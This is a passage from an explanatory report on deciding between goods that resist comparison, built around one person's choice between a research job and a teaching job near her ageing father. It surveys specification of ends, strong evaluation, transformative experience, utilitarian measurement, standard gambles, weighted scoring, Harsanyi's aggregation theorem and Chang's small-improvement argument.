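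On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle treats working out which goods are at stake as an intellectual problem, which people can get wrong. People wish for things because they think them good, but wishing doesn't make them good. The utilitarians Millgram describes hold the opposite view, that things matter because of people's mental states. But utilitarians who accept a list of basic goods can agree with Aristotle, so not all utilitarians disagree with their critics about this.

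Large projects show that a vague end gives little guidance for action. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes Aramis, an automated transport system on which French public bodies and their contractors spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Each passenger would enter a destination and ride there without stops or transfers. Nobody could have ordered a single part from that description, so the designers first had to decide what they were building. "A career in science" and "being there for my father" are similarly vague until Nadia specifies what they involve.

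Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this filling in "specification", and distinguishes it from both applying a rule by deduction and finding means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends and norms people start with are not absolute. Nadia may believe that children should look after their ageing parents without believing that this covers every child and every act. She can therefore make the norm more definite without abandoning it, for example by deciding that her father should have company most days and someone to call when he is ill. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson argues that people can do this rationally by specifying each end in light of their other ends, including those that conflict with it.

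Nadia could cheat by deciding that looking after her father means phoning him on Sundays, which would fit very well with moving away. If she only wanted her ends to fit together, she could always succeed by watering one of them down, so she also has to remember why that end was worth having. A utilitarian can check for this kind of cheating by asking what her father's weeks would be like under each version of looking after him.

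People may disagree even after honest specification. According to *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, Bernard Williams held that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation, and that what a person has reason to do is therefore partly indeterminate. Two people with Nadia's aims might picture different lives in the research city and reach different conclusions without either having reasoned badly.

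Tenenbaum bases a theory of instrumental rationality on vague ends. Its only basic principle is that people should take sufficient means to the ends they pursue. It follows that they should not pursue ends they cannot achieve together. Since ends are vague, people can achieve them more or less well, and each end gives its own ranking of the options. If someone is cooking for a cousin, pasta with truffles ranks above plain pasta as a meal but below it as a way of saving money. The theory has no general method for weighing one ranking against the other.

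In his main example, a man plans to have dinner and see a film, but finds that both films he would consider run from six until ten and the restaurants serve only between six and ten. He has to give up dinner or the film. He may judge one film much better than the other, but this only settles which film to see if he sees one. In a variation, he can either see a shorter film and eat at a favourite restaurant, or see the long film and eat at a mediocre diner that stays open until midnight. Both evenings achieve both ends, but each achieves a different one better. Instrumental rationality permits him to choose either.

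On this theory, a person can form an overall preference in two ways. He may have a further end of giving one end priority, as Tenenbaum puts time with his children above following his football team. Or one option may be better for all of his ends. Suppose a promotion offers him two good seats, for himself and his child, for $30, while a distant seat for himself alone costs $50. With the promotion he saves money, sees the match better and spends time with his child, so he doesn't have to weigh these ends against each other.

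Nadia's case is closer to that of the man with the long film. The research post ranks higher for her scientific work and the teaching post for closeness to her father, and she can't work out from either ranking which end to give up. Tenenbaum doubts that moral reasons would usually settle the choice. He considers the proposal that everyone must have the well-being of others as one of their most important ends. Under that proposal, someone who helps at a soup kitchen on Wednesdays could still join a football league that plays on Wednesdays and help others in another way. For a utilitarian, if helping on Wednesdays would do more good overall than any alternative, joining the league is wrong, however much the person does for others over a lifetime.

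### Which desires are worth having

People also ask whether an end deserves the importance they give it. Charles Taylor considers the ability to ask this essential to being a person. Meijer (2018) explains in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* that Taylor started from Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. Meijer gives the example of someone at the beach who chooses between vanilla and strawberry ice cream by taking whichever they feel like. If they then see a child drowning, they not only prefer to save the child but also think that desire is worthier than the desire to finish the ice cream, and they want to be someone who acts on it.

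Taylor calls the choice between flavours "weak evaluation", and someone who made every choice this way a "simple weigher". A strong evaluator judges desires as noble or base, deep or superficial, and so asks what kind of person to be. As a simple weigher, Nadia would ask how much she wants each post. As a strong evaluator, she would also ask whether curiosity or prestige draws her to research, and whether she wants to go home out of love or fear of failing. If she decided that fear was the reason, her desire to go home might be as strong as before, but she would no longer count it in favour of the teaching post.

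In "The Diversity of Goods", his essay in the Sen and Williams volume, Taylor tests whether people regard a good as higher by asking whether they would criticise someone who has no interest in it. Nobody need criticise a person for having no interest in getting rich, but people who value integrity see someone with no interest in it as cowardly or insensitive. Taylor imagines a man who sees no difference between caring for the flowers in his garden and caring for starving refugees, and acts in each case only as far as he feels interested. Most of us would find him alarming. Taylor adds that we admire people who achieve higher goods, sometimes despise those who fail to, and feel something like awe towards the goods themselves.

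He accuses utilitarians of reducing these distinctions to differences in the quantity of one good. He thinks they did this largely because it is hard to prove that one way of life is higher than another, while hardly anyone denies that happiness is better than misery. He compares them to a drunk who drops his key in a dark corner but looks for it under the street lamp because the light is better there.

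Taylor calls higher goods "incommensurable" with lesser ones. In this report's terms, he means they differ in kind, and he thinks we should be ready to sacrifice lesser goods for them. Options that differ in this way can still be ranked, since one is plainly better. Nadia would have no difficulty choosing if she saw research as her calling and her wish to go home as a liking for comfort. She struggles because she sees both science and devotion to her father as higher goods. Taylor recognises this situation, and thinks people have to fit several higher goods into one life and put them in some order, although they never finish doing so.

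Utilitarians who count love and understanding as components of well-being can answer Taylor much as they answered Nussbaum, by saying that a desire for prestige is a desire for something less valuable. According to Meijer, Taylor also observes that utilitarians are strong evaluators themselves, since they regard universal benevolence as something people ought to feel, not as one taste among others. Taylor concludes that the theory has no room for the ideal that makes it attractive. A utilitarian could answer that benevolence is admirable because of what it does for people, but someone moved by the ideal would probably feel that this is only part of the reason.

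Taylor thinks that a broader consequentialism would fail too. People have integrity when their acts express what really matters to them, whatever those acts bring about. A consequentialist can reply, as with the supper Nadia eats with her father, that the act is part of the outcome. Taylor suspects that this makes the term "consequentialism" so broad that it means nothing, but the consequentialist's view still differs from Taylor's. Suppose Nadia could lead several colleagues to live more honestly by making one insincere speech. A consequentialist who counts everyone's integrity equally would have to favour the speech, other things being equal. Someone who values integrity as Taylor describes it would care especially that her own words were sincere. Counting integrity as a good therefore leaves out part of what it means to a person who has it.

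### Choices that change the chooser

So far Nadia has been judging her desires as they are now, but either post might change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies what she calls transformative experiences, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as experiences that change a person and also teach them something they could not have imagined otherwise. Tasting a durian fruit for the first time teaches a person something without changing them. Someone who has heard that it smells of dead rats still does not know what it tastes like. Becoming a parent is a standard example of a transformative experience because it can also change what someone cares about most.

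Nadia's choice could work in this way, though more slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry notes that love can transform people gradually, even though no single coffee or dinner does. Ten years of helping her father might make Nadia care much less about scientific recognition, while she might no longer feel close to her friends at home after ten years in a laboratory. She may end up glad of whichever post she takes.

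This creates a problem for utilitarians who count satisfied preferences. Some philosophers base rational choice on a person's present preferences, and others on all the preferences the person will have over a lifetime. Some of Nadia's present preferences favour one post and some favour the other, and she may no longer have them when she lives with the result. Her future preferences depend on which post she takes, so she can't use them as a fixed standard for comparing the posts. She could compare how satisfied she would be in each life, but then she would have to count it in a post's favour if she came to want less by taking it.

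One reply is that other people's reports are evidence. Someone who has never had a tooth out can learn from others that it hurts. Bales's advice to ask both people who left ageing parents and people who stayed applies here too. Nadia can learn from them how such lives usually go without having to imagine exactly what each life would feel like.

In her *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul describes someone whose gut feeling is that becoming a vampire would be disgusting, while the vampires all say that it is wonderful. The bite may have changed what they want, in which case an ordinary person can learn little from their enthusiasm about whether to join them. Similarly, scientists who moved away from their families may be glad they did because the move changed what they want.

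The reply still works if Nadia asks people how they spend their evenings, which friends they have lost and how their parents managed, as well as whether they are glad. She can then judge their lives against a list of basic goods, without relying entirely on their own approval. A hedonist can use reports of how people feel from day to day. Changing preferences are therefore a serious difficulty for one account of well-being rather than for utilitarianism as such. Paul herself suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Nadia may well want this, but she would discover something in either post.

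### Whether the list comes before the comparison

A utilitarian can reply to all these critics that they are describing an inquiry into what well-being consists in. When Nadia works out what she means by closeness, or decides that a desire is unworthy, she is learning what the outcomes contain and how good they are. Comparing the outcomes is a further step that requires this knowledge.

This answer explains how Nadia could spend most of her two weeks interpreting her aims, with little time on anything that looks like weighing, and still be doing what a utilitarian would advise. It also explains how talking to a friend can help even when the friend has no new information about either post. The friend may ask what she is afraid of missing, and she may realise that it is her father's ordinary days rather than the holidays.

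But some of what Nadia considers is not about well-being. Even if she were convinced that leaving her father would not affect his happiness or her own, she might still think it disloyal. The utilitarian can say that loyalty is a component of her well-being, but her reason for thinking it disloyal to leave is not that her own life would go worse. As with George's opposition to chemical weapons, the utilitarian has replaced her judgment with one about well-being. A utilitarian can also call her judgment a mistake or a useful habit of mind, but that would be correcting her deliberation instead of describing it.

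Nadia also cannot always finish listing the goods before she starts comparing them. She may decide that her father needs company most days, rather than every day, partly because daily visits would take time from her research. If she then weighs her research against this reduced standard, she favors her research twice. She can avoid this by first asking what would be best for her father if nothing else were at stake, and then how much of that she is willing to give up.

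Sometimes specification settles the matter. Suppose Nadia realises that what she loves about science is working things out with other people. She then learns that the research post would mostly involve managing grants, while the school has a small laboratory where she could run experiments with students. The teaching post would now be better for both her science and her father. Or suppose her father tells her that he has plenty of company and would hate her to give up her work for him. If she believes him, and being a good daughter means respecting what he wants, that end no longer seems to require the teaching post.

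As a utilitarian can point out, Nadia still compared the options and found one better in every respect that matters to her. But she did so without a common unit, a total or even a rough idea of amounts. Wiggins or Tenenbaum would have given her the same advice, and the utilitarian would add only that she should check the effects on the students and patients. Such cases give no support to the idea that people choose by adding up well-being. If most hard choices ended this way, they would count heavily against that idea as a description of how people choose, but these philosophers argue from examples and do not show how often that happens.

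It does not happen in Nadia's actual case. When she specifies her aims honestly, she finds that she wants to work on one particular problem, which she can do only in the research post. She also wants to be part of her father's ordinary week, which she can do only if she lives nearby. She could hope that some version of "science" would fit with some version of "family" until she worked out what she wanted from each and saw that she couldn't have both.

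## Putting different goods on one scale

Nadia now has to decide how much of her research she would give up for time with her father, and a utilitarian needs to know how much each is worth. Bentham hoped to find out by measuring pleasures directly. Mill relied on the judgment of people who had experienced both pleasures, and twentieth-century theorists worked out numbers from a person's own comparisons.

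### Bentham's measurement of pleasure

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham lists four things that affect how valuable a pleasure is to the person who has it: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. For judging acts he adds two more. Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures, or a pain to more pains, and purity is the chance that it will not lead to feelings of the opposite kind. He then adds a seventh, extent, which is the number of people the act affects.

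To assess the teaching post, Nadia would start with someone it affects directly, such as her father. She would assign a value to each pleasure and pain it would first cause him, perhaps the Sunday lunches and the arguments about how he keeps his house, and then to each later one that these would lead to. She would total the pleasures and the pains separately and find the balance. She would repeat this for herself, her friends, each student and everyone else affected, then weigh the people who gain overall against the people who lose, before doing the same for the research post.

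Bentham explains how to add these values, but in this chapter he gives no unit of intensity and no rule for combining intensity with duration. If an hour of excitement in the laboratory is more intense than an hour at lunch, Nadia still doesn't know how many lunches it is worth. Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a modern defence of Bentham's kind of theory, uses the smallest difference in well-being as the unit, even if it is too small to notice. Such differences can exist. Nadia might notice no change in her mood from Monday to Tuesday, or from Tuesday to Wednesday, yet feel plainly better on Wednesday than on Monday. But she could not count these units in an evening. Tännsjö also accepts the disturbing consequence that enough unnoticeable gains to people who are already very happy could justify torturing one person.

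Later utilitarians have reason to drop one item on Bentham's list, the nearness of a pleasure. If Nadia counted each year of her life at 90 per cent of the year before, the tenth year would count about 39 per cent as much as the first. This would favour the teaching post, where she would see her father at once, over research that might take ten years to succeed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, mentions the view that people should be impartial between the parts of their lives and so should not discount later years. That view fits well with counting everyone equally, and utilitarians who accept it can still allow for the uncertainty of distant pleasures, which Bentham lists separately.

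Bentham thought that people already use his method when they see their interests clearly. His example was land, whose value depends on how long the owner will have it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. But Bentham admitted that nobody valuing land thinks about the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. The example therefore supports only the easier parts of the method. Nadia can estimate how long each post will last, but she can't work out how much an hour of each life is worth.

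### Sidgwick's doubts

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick asked whether people can make the comparisons that Bentham's method requires. He was a utilitarian himself, and he thought the idea of the greatest happiness rested on the assumption that pleasures and pains have definite quantitative relations to one another.

People can feel only their present pleasures, so they usually have to compare a pleasure with one they remember or imagine. Feeling two at once does not help much, because they tend to interfere with each other or blend. Someone making a choice has to imagine both pleasures. Sidgwick found that his own comparisons seldom gave clear results. He often could not tell which of two dishes he was enjoying more, and he found pleasures of different kinds even harder to compare. He usually could not say with any confidence whether work was more pleasant than rest, or whether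 understanding something scientific was more pleasant than doing good. Nadia's comparison is much like the last one.

His judgments of the same experiences also changed over time. He could easily imagine the dread he had felt before being seasick but not the nausea itself, although he knew the nausea had been far worse. He suggested that people look back on hard times with pleasure because they recall the excitement of the struggle better than the pain. Nadia may remember the excitement of her doctorate better than the months of failed experiments. Her mood will also affect her judgment, since people who are tired at the end of a day cannot properly imagine the pleasure of exercise or hard thinking. Waiting until she is calm may not help, because pleasures that depend on enthusiasm look dull to someone who feels none.

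Sidgwick also pointed out that nobody can verify that each pleasure has a definite degree, because a person would have to feel two pleasures together exactly as they had felt them separately. He still believed that each does, because the belief seemed irresistible on reflection and nothing in experience contradicted it. In practice, he suggested comparing pleasures at different times and in different moods, and averaging the results if they disagreed. He expected only a rough approximation, and he went on relying on such comparisons while wishing for some other method to check them against. Nadia could make these comparisons every evening for two weeks, but a rough approximation would be little help unless one post were much better than the other.

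### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority's verdict is final. Mill is best known for using this test to argue that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, but as Gibbs (1986) notes in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, he held that only the feelings and judgment of experienced people can measure either quality or quantity. Very different kinds of pleasure can therefore be compared by the same test.

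The distinction between higher and lower pleasures does not help Nadia much. Mill ranked the pleasures of the intellect and the feelings above those of mere sensation, so both her research and her father's company would count as higher. She might conclude that both matter more than the comforts she could buy with extra pay. But if she thought that no amount of comfort could outweigh even a little research, she would have to accept any cut in pay for one more hour in the laboratory.

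Good judges are also hard to find. Nadia could ask scientists who later went home to teach, but they will have lived the two lives at different ages. Mill says that people lose the capacity for higher pleasures when their work and company leave no room for those pleasures. A scientist who moved away twenty years ago may no longer be able to enjoy close family life, and so may not be competent to compare the two. Plato argued that philosophers have tried both intellectual and bodily pleasures and prefer the intellectual ones, and Sidgwick raised the related problem that philosophers may not enjoy bodily pleasures very much. Even if most scientists prefer research to time with their families, Nadia may not.

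Even with excellent judges, a vote ranks the options without measuring how much better one is than another. If 70 out of 100 prefer the research life, they may all prefer it only slightly, and nobody could tell from the vote whether the difference outweighs her father's loneliness. Majority votes may not even produce a ranking. Suppose there is a third job, in a hospital laboratory an hour from her father. One judge ranks research first, teaching second and the hospital third. Another ranks them teaching, hospital, research, and a third ranks them hospital, research, teaching. Two out of three then prefer research to teaching, two prefer teaching to the hospital, and two prefer the hospital to research. This is the Condorcet paradox, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses as an exercise about majority rule.

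### Numbers from a person's own comparisons

Until the early twentieth century, people widely understood utility as a psychological quantity, often pleasure. Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto then argued that choices were the only secure evidence about it. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can rank the drinks, but we can't tell how much better one is than another. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent this ranking as well as 100, 0 and −8. Such numbers are ordinal, meaning that preferred options get higher numbers but the size of the gaps means nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how, in the 1930s, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued that economists should use only ordinal utility, so that economics would not depend on the psychology of pleasure.

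Ordinal numbers are enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but not for choosing under risk. Suppose that Nadia ranks successful research first, teaching second and failed research third, and that the research has an even chance of success. She could number these outcomes 3, 2 and 1, or 10, 2 and 1, since both sets fit her ranking. The research post averages 2 on the first set, which ties with teaching, but 5.5 on the second, which is well above teaching's 2.

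Frank Ramsey noticed in 1926 that choices under risk could supply the missing information. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea, now known as the standard gamble. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how it works. Nadia first picks two lives as fixed points. She gives a utility of 0 to the worst life she could realistically end up with in her work, family life and income, and a utility of 1 to the best she could hope for in all three, perhaps running a research group in her home town. She then imagines choosing between the research post for certain and a gamble that would give her the best life with some probability and otherwise the worst.

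She might take the gamble if it offered a 95 per cent chance of the best life, and she would refuse it at 20 per cent. Suppose she is indifferent between the gamble and the research post at 66 per cent. The expected utility of the gamble is then 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0 = 0.66, so the research post also has a utility of 0.66. If she is indifferent between the gamble and the teaching post at 64 per cent, the teaching post has a utility of 0.64.

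The 0.66 describes which gambles she would accept in place of the research post. It does not mean that she would be 66 per cent satisfied there, or that research is about 3 per cent better than teaching. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps between options are not. Whatever zero and unit she chose, the gap between the worst life and the research post would be almost twice as large as the gap between the research post and the best life.

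Utility in this sense is a way of representing the pattern in a person's preferences, so Nadia can have utilities without feeling these numbers or thinking of them when she chooses. The numbers are part of the representation, just as a pencil's length is 19 or 7.48 depending on whether we measure it in centimetres or inches.

The method works only if the preferences fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that it works if and only if they meet certain conditions:

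- *Completeness.* Of any two options, Nadia prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is the condition most in doubt in her case.
- *Transitivity.* If she prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. The textbook's Maurice breaks this condition. He would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying at home would be cowardly.
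- *Continuity.* If she ranks a post between the best life and the worst, some gambles between those lives are better than the post and some are worse. She would break this condition if she refused even the tiniest risk of the worst life.
- *Independence.* If she prefers research to teaching, she also prefers a half chance of research to a half chance of teaching, provided that the other half of each gamble is the same.
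- *Reduction.* She cares about the final chances of each outcome, not how many stages the gamble has.

Even if Nadia meets all these conditions, her utilities may not measure her well-being. If she hates taking risks, she might want an 80 per cent chance of the best life before she would give up the research post. The post's utility would then be 0.8, but her dislike of risk doesn't make the post any better for her. *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, an encyclopedia article, therefore says that such utility is cardinal only with respect to lotteries. Other theorists define utility by how strongly a person desires something, as *Separability* does. On that definition, preferences are evidence of utility but do not constitute it.

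Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, argues that if the goods in a choice have no common unit, expected utility theory is at best a crude rule of thumb for choosing between them. The standard gamble provides a unit for Nadia's preferences, if she can answer the questions, but it does not show that her answers correspond to amounts of value, so it does not prove Chang wrong. A utilitarian who thinks that well-being consists in satisfied preferences may be content with a unit for preferences. Anyone who thinks it consists in pleasure or in several basic goods has to treat Nadia's answers as estimates that could be mistaken.

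### Scoring Nadia's two posts

A standard gamble requires Nadia to judge each post as a whole, which she finds hard, while weighted scoring lets her judge it in parts. The classic account of weighted scoring is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, and the method is common in teaching. *Making Good Choices*, a student text, also applies it to a job choice with three objectives.

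Nadia makes three scales from 0 to 100, one for work, one for family and friends, and one for income. On each, 0 is the worst she could realistically face and 100 is the best. If her income scale runs from £40,000 to £45,000, the research post, which pays £43,500, scores 70, and the teaching post, which pays £42,500, scores 50. The pay is about the same, but the scores are 20 points apart because the scale covers a small range. A score of 30 for family and friends means that the research post would take her three-tenths of the way from the worst to the best, measured by how much each improvement matters to her.

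Nadia then needs weights, because 100 points of work may matter more than 100 points of income. To set them, she has to compare particular amounts of each good, since asking whether family is more important than work in general would not help. Chang observes that happiness may usually contribute more to a good life than the pleasure of eating, but the best meal of a lifetime could still contribute more than the happiness of getting a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance.

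Swing weights are one way to do this. Nadia imagines a job that scores 0 on all three scales and asks which single improvement, from 0 to 100, she would want most. Suppose she picks work and gives that swing 100 points. She thinks the swing in family and friends matters 70 per cent as much, and the swing in income 30 per cent as much. The points add up to 200, so she divides each by 200 and gets weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15.

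The weights therefore set a rate of exchange between goods. With these weights, ten more points of work are worth about 33 points of income to Nadia, or roughly £1,700 a year. She can check whether she would give up that much income for the better work.

On another day she might think the swing in family and friends matters most, the swing in work about 89 per cent as much, and the swing in income about 33 per cent as much. Her weights would then be 0.45 for family and friends, 0.4 for work and 0.15 for income.

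| | Work | Family and friends | Income | Total with weights 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.45, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (research) | 90 | 30 | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| B (teaching) | 50 | 90 | 50 | 64 | 68 |

With the weights that favour work, the research post gets 45 points from work, 10.5 from family and friends and 10.5 from income. The teaching post gets 25, 31.5 and 7.5, so research wins by 2 points. With the weights that favour family, teaching wins by 8. If income stays at 0.15, the posts tie when work is weighted at 0.48 and family and friends at 0.37, so moving just over 0.02 from work to family would put the teaching post ahead.

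The totals of 66 and 64 match the results of the standard gamble, since totals of 0 and 100 stand for the same worst and best lives used in the gamble. They would not match if Nadia were especially cautious about gambles. A+ scores higher than A whatever weights she uses, as long as income has some weight, so the method passes the easiest test of a standard for judging choices.

### Counting everyone affected

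The scores so far cover only Nadia's own life, but a utilitarian also has to count the other people affected. The following amounts are invented, on the assumption that a point means the same for everyone. Suppose her father would be 15 points better off if she came home. She would also be a slightly better teacher than whoever else the school could hire, which would be worth a tenth of a point to each of 100 students. In the research post, she would raise the chance of a treatment by one percentage point, and the treatment would be worth 5 points to each of 1,000 patients. Whoever takes the post she turns down would gain about the same either way.

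| | In favour of A | In favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, with the weights that favour work | 2 | |
| Her father | | 15 |
| The students (100 × 0.1) | | 10 |
| The patients (0.01 × 1,000 × 5) | 50 | |
| Total | 52 | 25 |

Research now scores 27 points higher than teaching. If Nadia uses the weights that favour family, research still scores higher, by 50 to 33. But if another biologist would do the research almost as well, Nadia might raise the chance of the treatment by only one in a thousand. The patients' expected gain would then fall to 5 points, and teaching would score higher with either set of weights. For a utilitarian, how much Nadia cares about work and family may therefore matter less than a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well.

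A utilitarian can also easily count Nadia's father twice. If she gave the teaching post 90 for family partly because she wants him to be well for his own sake, her score already includes his well-being. To avoid this, a utilitarian could leave out desires about other people's lives and count only what her father's company adds to her own life. Sen and Williams say that giving more weight to people's personal preferences than to their preferences about others departs from utilitarianism. That seems right if well-being consists in satisfying every desire. A utilitarian with a narrower account of well-being can reply that desires about other people's lives were never part of it.

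In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out what his theorem requires. Each person's preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so must the overall ranking of outcomes as better or worse for everyone together. The overall ranking must also fit people's preferences in the way the Pareto condition requires. Two options are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, and one option is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi applied this condition to gambles as well as to certain outcomes, and proved that the overall ranking must then follow a sum of individual utilities.

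An example shows how such mild assumptions lead to a sum. Suppose that an outcome in which Nadia has 20 units of utility and her father has none is as good overall as one in which he has 20 and she has none. If a coin toss decides between them, each person has an expected utility of 10. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed outcome in which each has 10, so by the Pareto condition these are equally good. But the toss is also exactly as good as either unequal outcome, because it always leads to one of them and they are equally good. So 20 for one person and none for the other is as good as 10 for each.

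People who think equality matters will reject that conclusion, so they have to reject one of the assumptions behind it. According to the textbook, if they accept expected utility as the right way to evaluate gambles, they should reject the Pareto condition for gambles. They can then say that the coin toss is worse than 10 each, even though neither Nadia nor her father minds which they get, because the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. The condition also implies that nothing can make an outcome worse without affecting someone's utility, so Nadia's thought that leaving would be disloyal, whatever it did to anyone's well-being, cannot count. Sen and Williams complain that individual people matter no more in a utilitarian total than individual petrol tanks do in a country's fuel consumption.

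Harsanyi's theorem also does not show how to compare one person's utility with another's. Each person's scale has an arbitrary unit, so the sum is right only if the units are comparable. Suppose that on her father's own scale, from his worst realistic life to his best, Nadia's return would be worth 30 points. The table counts it as 15, which assumes that one of his points is worth half of one of hers. Their choices between gambles could not show whether this is correct. A utilitarian has to compare them in some other way, for example by how each would feel and what each could do. Tännsjö defends such comparisons as meaningful, and people do make rough ones. Nadia can tell that a lonely winter would be worse for her father than missing a conference would be for her, but it is much harder to say whether one of his points is worth half of one of hers or a third.

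### How weighted scoring goes wrong

People often set weights without looking at the ranges of their scales. Suppose Nadia widens her income scale to run from £25,000 to £50,000. The research post now scores 74 for income and the teaching post 70. If she keeps the weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, research totals 66.6 and teaching 67. Teaching now wins, even though neither the jobs nor her preferences have changed.

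A reversal like this shows that the weights are wrong. The income scale now covers £25,000 instead of £5,000, so a swing from bottom to top should count five times as much. If Nadia raises the income weight from 0.15 to 0.75 and divides all three weights by their new sum of 1.6, research wins again, by 1.25 points. She can guard against this mistake by redrawing a scale and asking the swing questions again. If the ranking changes, she was probably answering a question about importance in general.

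Splitting one good into several can also change the result. In the textbook's example, someone choosing a flat scores location, size and cost, and a suburban flat gets 0 while a central one gets −2. Then they add rows for the shorter commute and the chance to get up later, and the scores reverse because they have counted the central flat's good location three times. Nadia would also count one good three times if she scored "interesting problem", "scientific progress" and "using my training" separately without reducing the weight of each.

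Adding scores also assumes that each good contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Economists call the condition for this strong separability. If two options are the same in some respects, changing those respects in the same way for both must not change which option the person prefers. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when at least three things matter to a person with complete and transitive preferences, adding scores can represent those preferences if and only if they are strongly separable (with a technical condition for some infinite cases).

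Nadia may fail this test, as Moore's warning about valuing goods separately suggests. On the weights that favour work, ten more points of work are worth about £1,700 of pay wherever she lives. But suppose she would give up £2,500 for them if she could talk about her results with her father and friends, and only £500 if she went home to an empty flat. Then the value of work depends on her family life, and no fixed weights can represent her preferences. She can check this by asking herself how much pay she would give up for the better work, first imagining a good family life and then a poor one.

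According to the textbook, when preferences are not separable, the list may be missing something the person cares about. Nadia could add "sharing my work with people I love" as a fourth good with its own score. This helps if a few additions are enough. If she has to add an item for every combination of work and family, she is in effect scoring whole lives and loses the advantage of judging them in parts.

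Her answers may also depend on how she asks herself the question. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) discuss an experiment on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the experimenters gave the results as the number of patients who would survive, 18 per cent of people preferred radiation. When they gave the same results as the number who would die, 44 per cent did.

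Nadia could test herself in a similar way. She might ask how much pay she would give up to live near her father, and then how much extra pay would make up for living far away. If the answers imply very different weights for family, she has not found a reliable weight. Perhaps the first question made her think of his lunches and the second of his illnesses, in which case she can ask both questions again with lunches and illnesses in mind. If the difference remains, Blume and colleagues would allow her to have several sets of utilities, which they interpret as a lack of confidence in her tastes.

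### Whether the numbers record a decision already made

A critic may suspect that Nadia has already decided on the research post and has given work a weight of 0.5 because that produces the answer she wants. This charge also has a theoretical version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that we can start with utilities and use them to tell people what to prefer, or start with preferences and derive the utilities from them. If Nadia's utilities come from her preferences, telling her to choose the post with more utility seems to mean telling her to choose the post she already prefers.

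This is not true of the standard gamble, because the utilities don't come from Nadia's preference between the two posts. She compares each post with the same best and worst lives, never with the other post. We can find out which of two people is taller by measuring each against the same door frame, even if they have never stood side by side. In the same way, Nadia's answers of 66 and 64 per cent imply that she should prefer research, which she may not have known. With swing weights, she doesn't need to think about either post until she scores them.

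Whether Nadia is only recording a decision she has already made therefore depends on how she gets the numbers. She can set the weights first, then ask a friend who knows both jobs to score the posts. She can also try the weights on someone else's choice, in which she has no stake. If the total could have gone against the post she was hoping for, and she would have taken that result seriously, she is using the numbers to help her decide.

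Suppose the total goes against teaching, and she is disappointed and wants to change the weights. She may have a good reason to. She may realise that when she imagined the worst family life, she thought of seeing her father only at Christmas and forgot that he might be ill with nobody to call. Raising the weight of family would then correct a mistake, and she would have the same reason to raise it if teaching were already ahead. But if her only reason is that she dislikes the result, she has made her decision without using the numbers.

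The numbers are most useful when no reasonable weights would change the result. Suppose long hours reduced the teaching post's score for family and friends from 90 to 50. That score would still be higher than the research post's, but all of the teaching post's scores would be 50, so its total would be 50 with any weights. The research post would get 66 or 60, depending on the weights. With income still at 0.15, Nadia would have to give family and friends a weight of more than about 0.62 for teaching to score higher, and she could ask herself whether she cares about them that much. She might not have seen this as clearly by comparing the two jobs as wholes.

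The critic has a stronger point in Nadia's actual case, because a small change in the weights reverses the result. She might answer the swing questions in favour of work on Monday and family on Thursday, after thinking just as carefully both times. If she added up only Monday's numbers and told her father that the result settled her choice, the critic would be right about her.

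## Testing whether the options can be ranked

Whichever weights Nadia uses, her scores either rank the two posts or make them tie. She still can't say which is better, and she may conclude that they are equally good. She can check this with A+, the better-paid version of the research post.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this check the "small-improvement argument". With goodness as a life for Nadia as the covering value, it goes as follows:

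1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either, so they are unranked.

The conclusion follows because, if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Suppose A+ pays £500 a year more than A. With the weights that tie A and B at 64.8 points, A+ gets 66.3. If the posts were equally good, the extra £500 would make research the better choice and Nadia could stop worrying, but in fact it would hardly help her.

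The best-known example comes from Joseph Raz, who in 1986 described a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it seem better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces similar arguments about preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce credited one to Howard Raiffa.

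The argument rules out only exact equality. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) imagine the chair of a hiring committee saying that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that, in that case, teaching one more class would have made one candidate's CV better than the other's. People often use "equally good" loosely, and Nadia could still say in that sense that her two posts are equally good.

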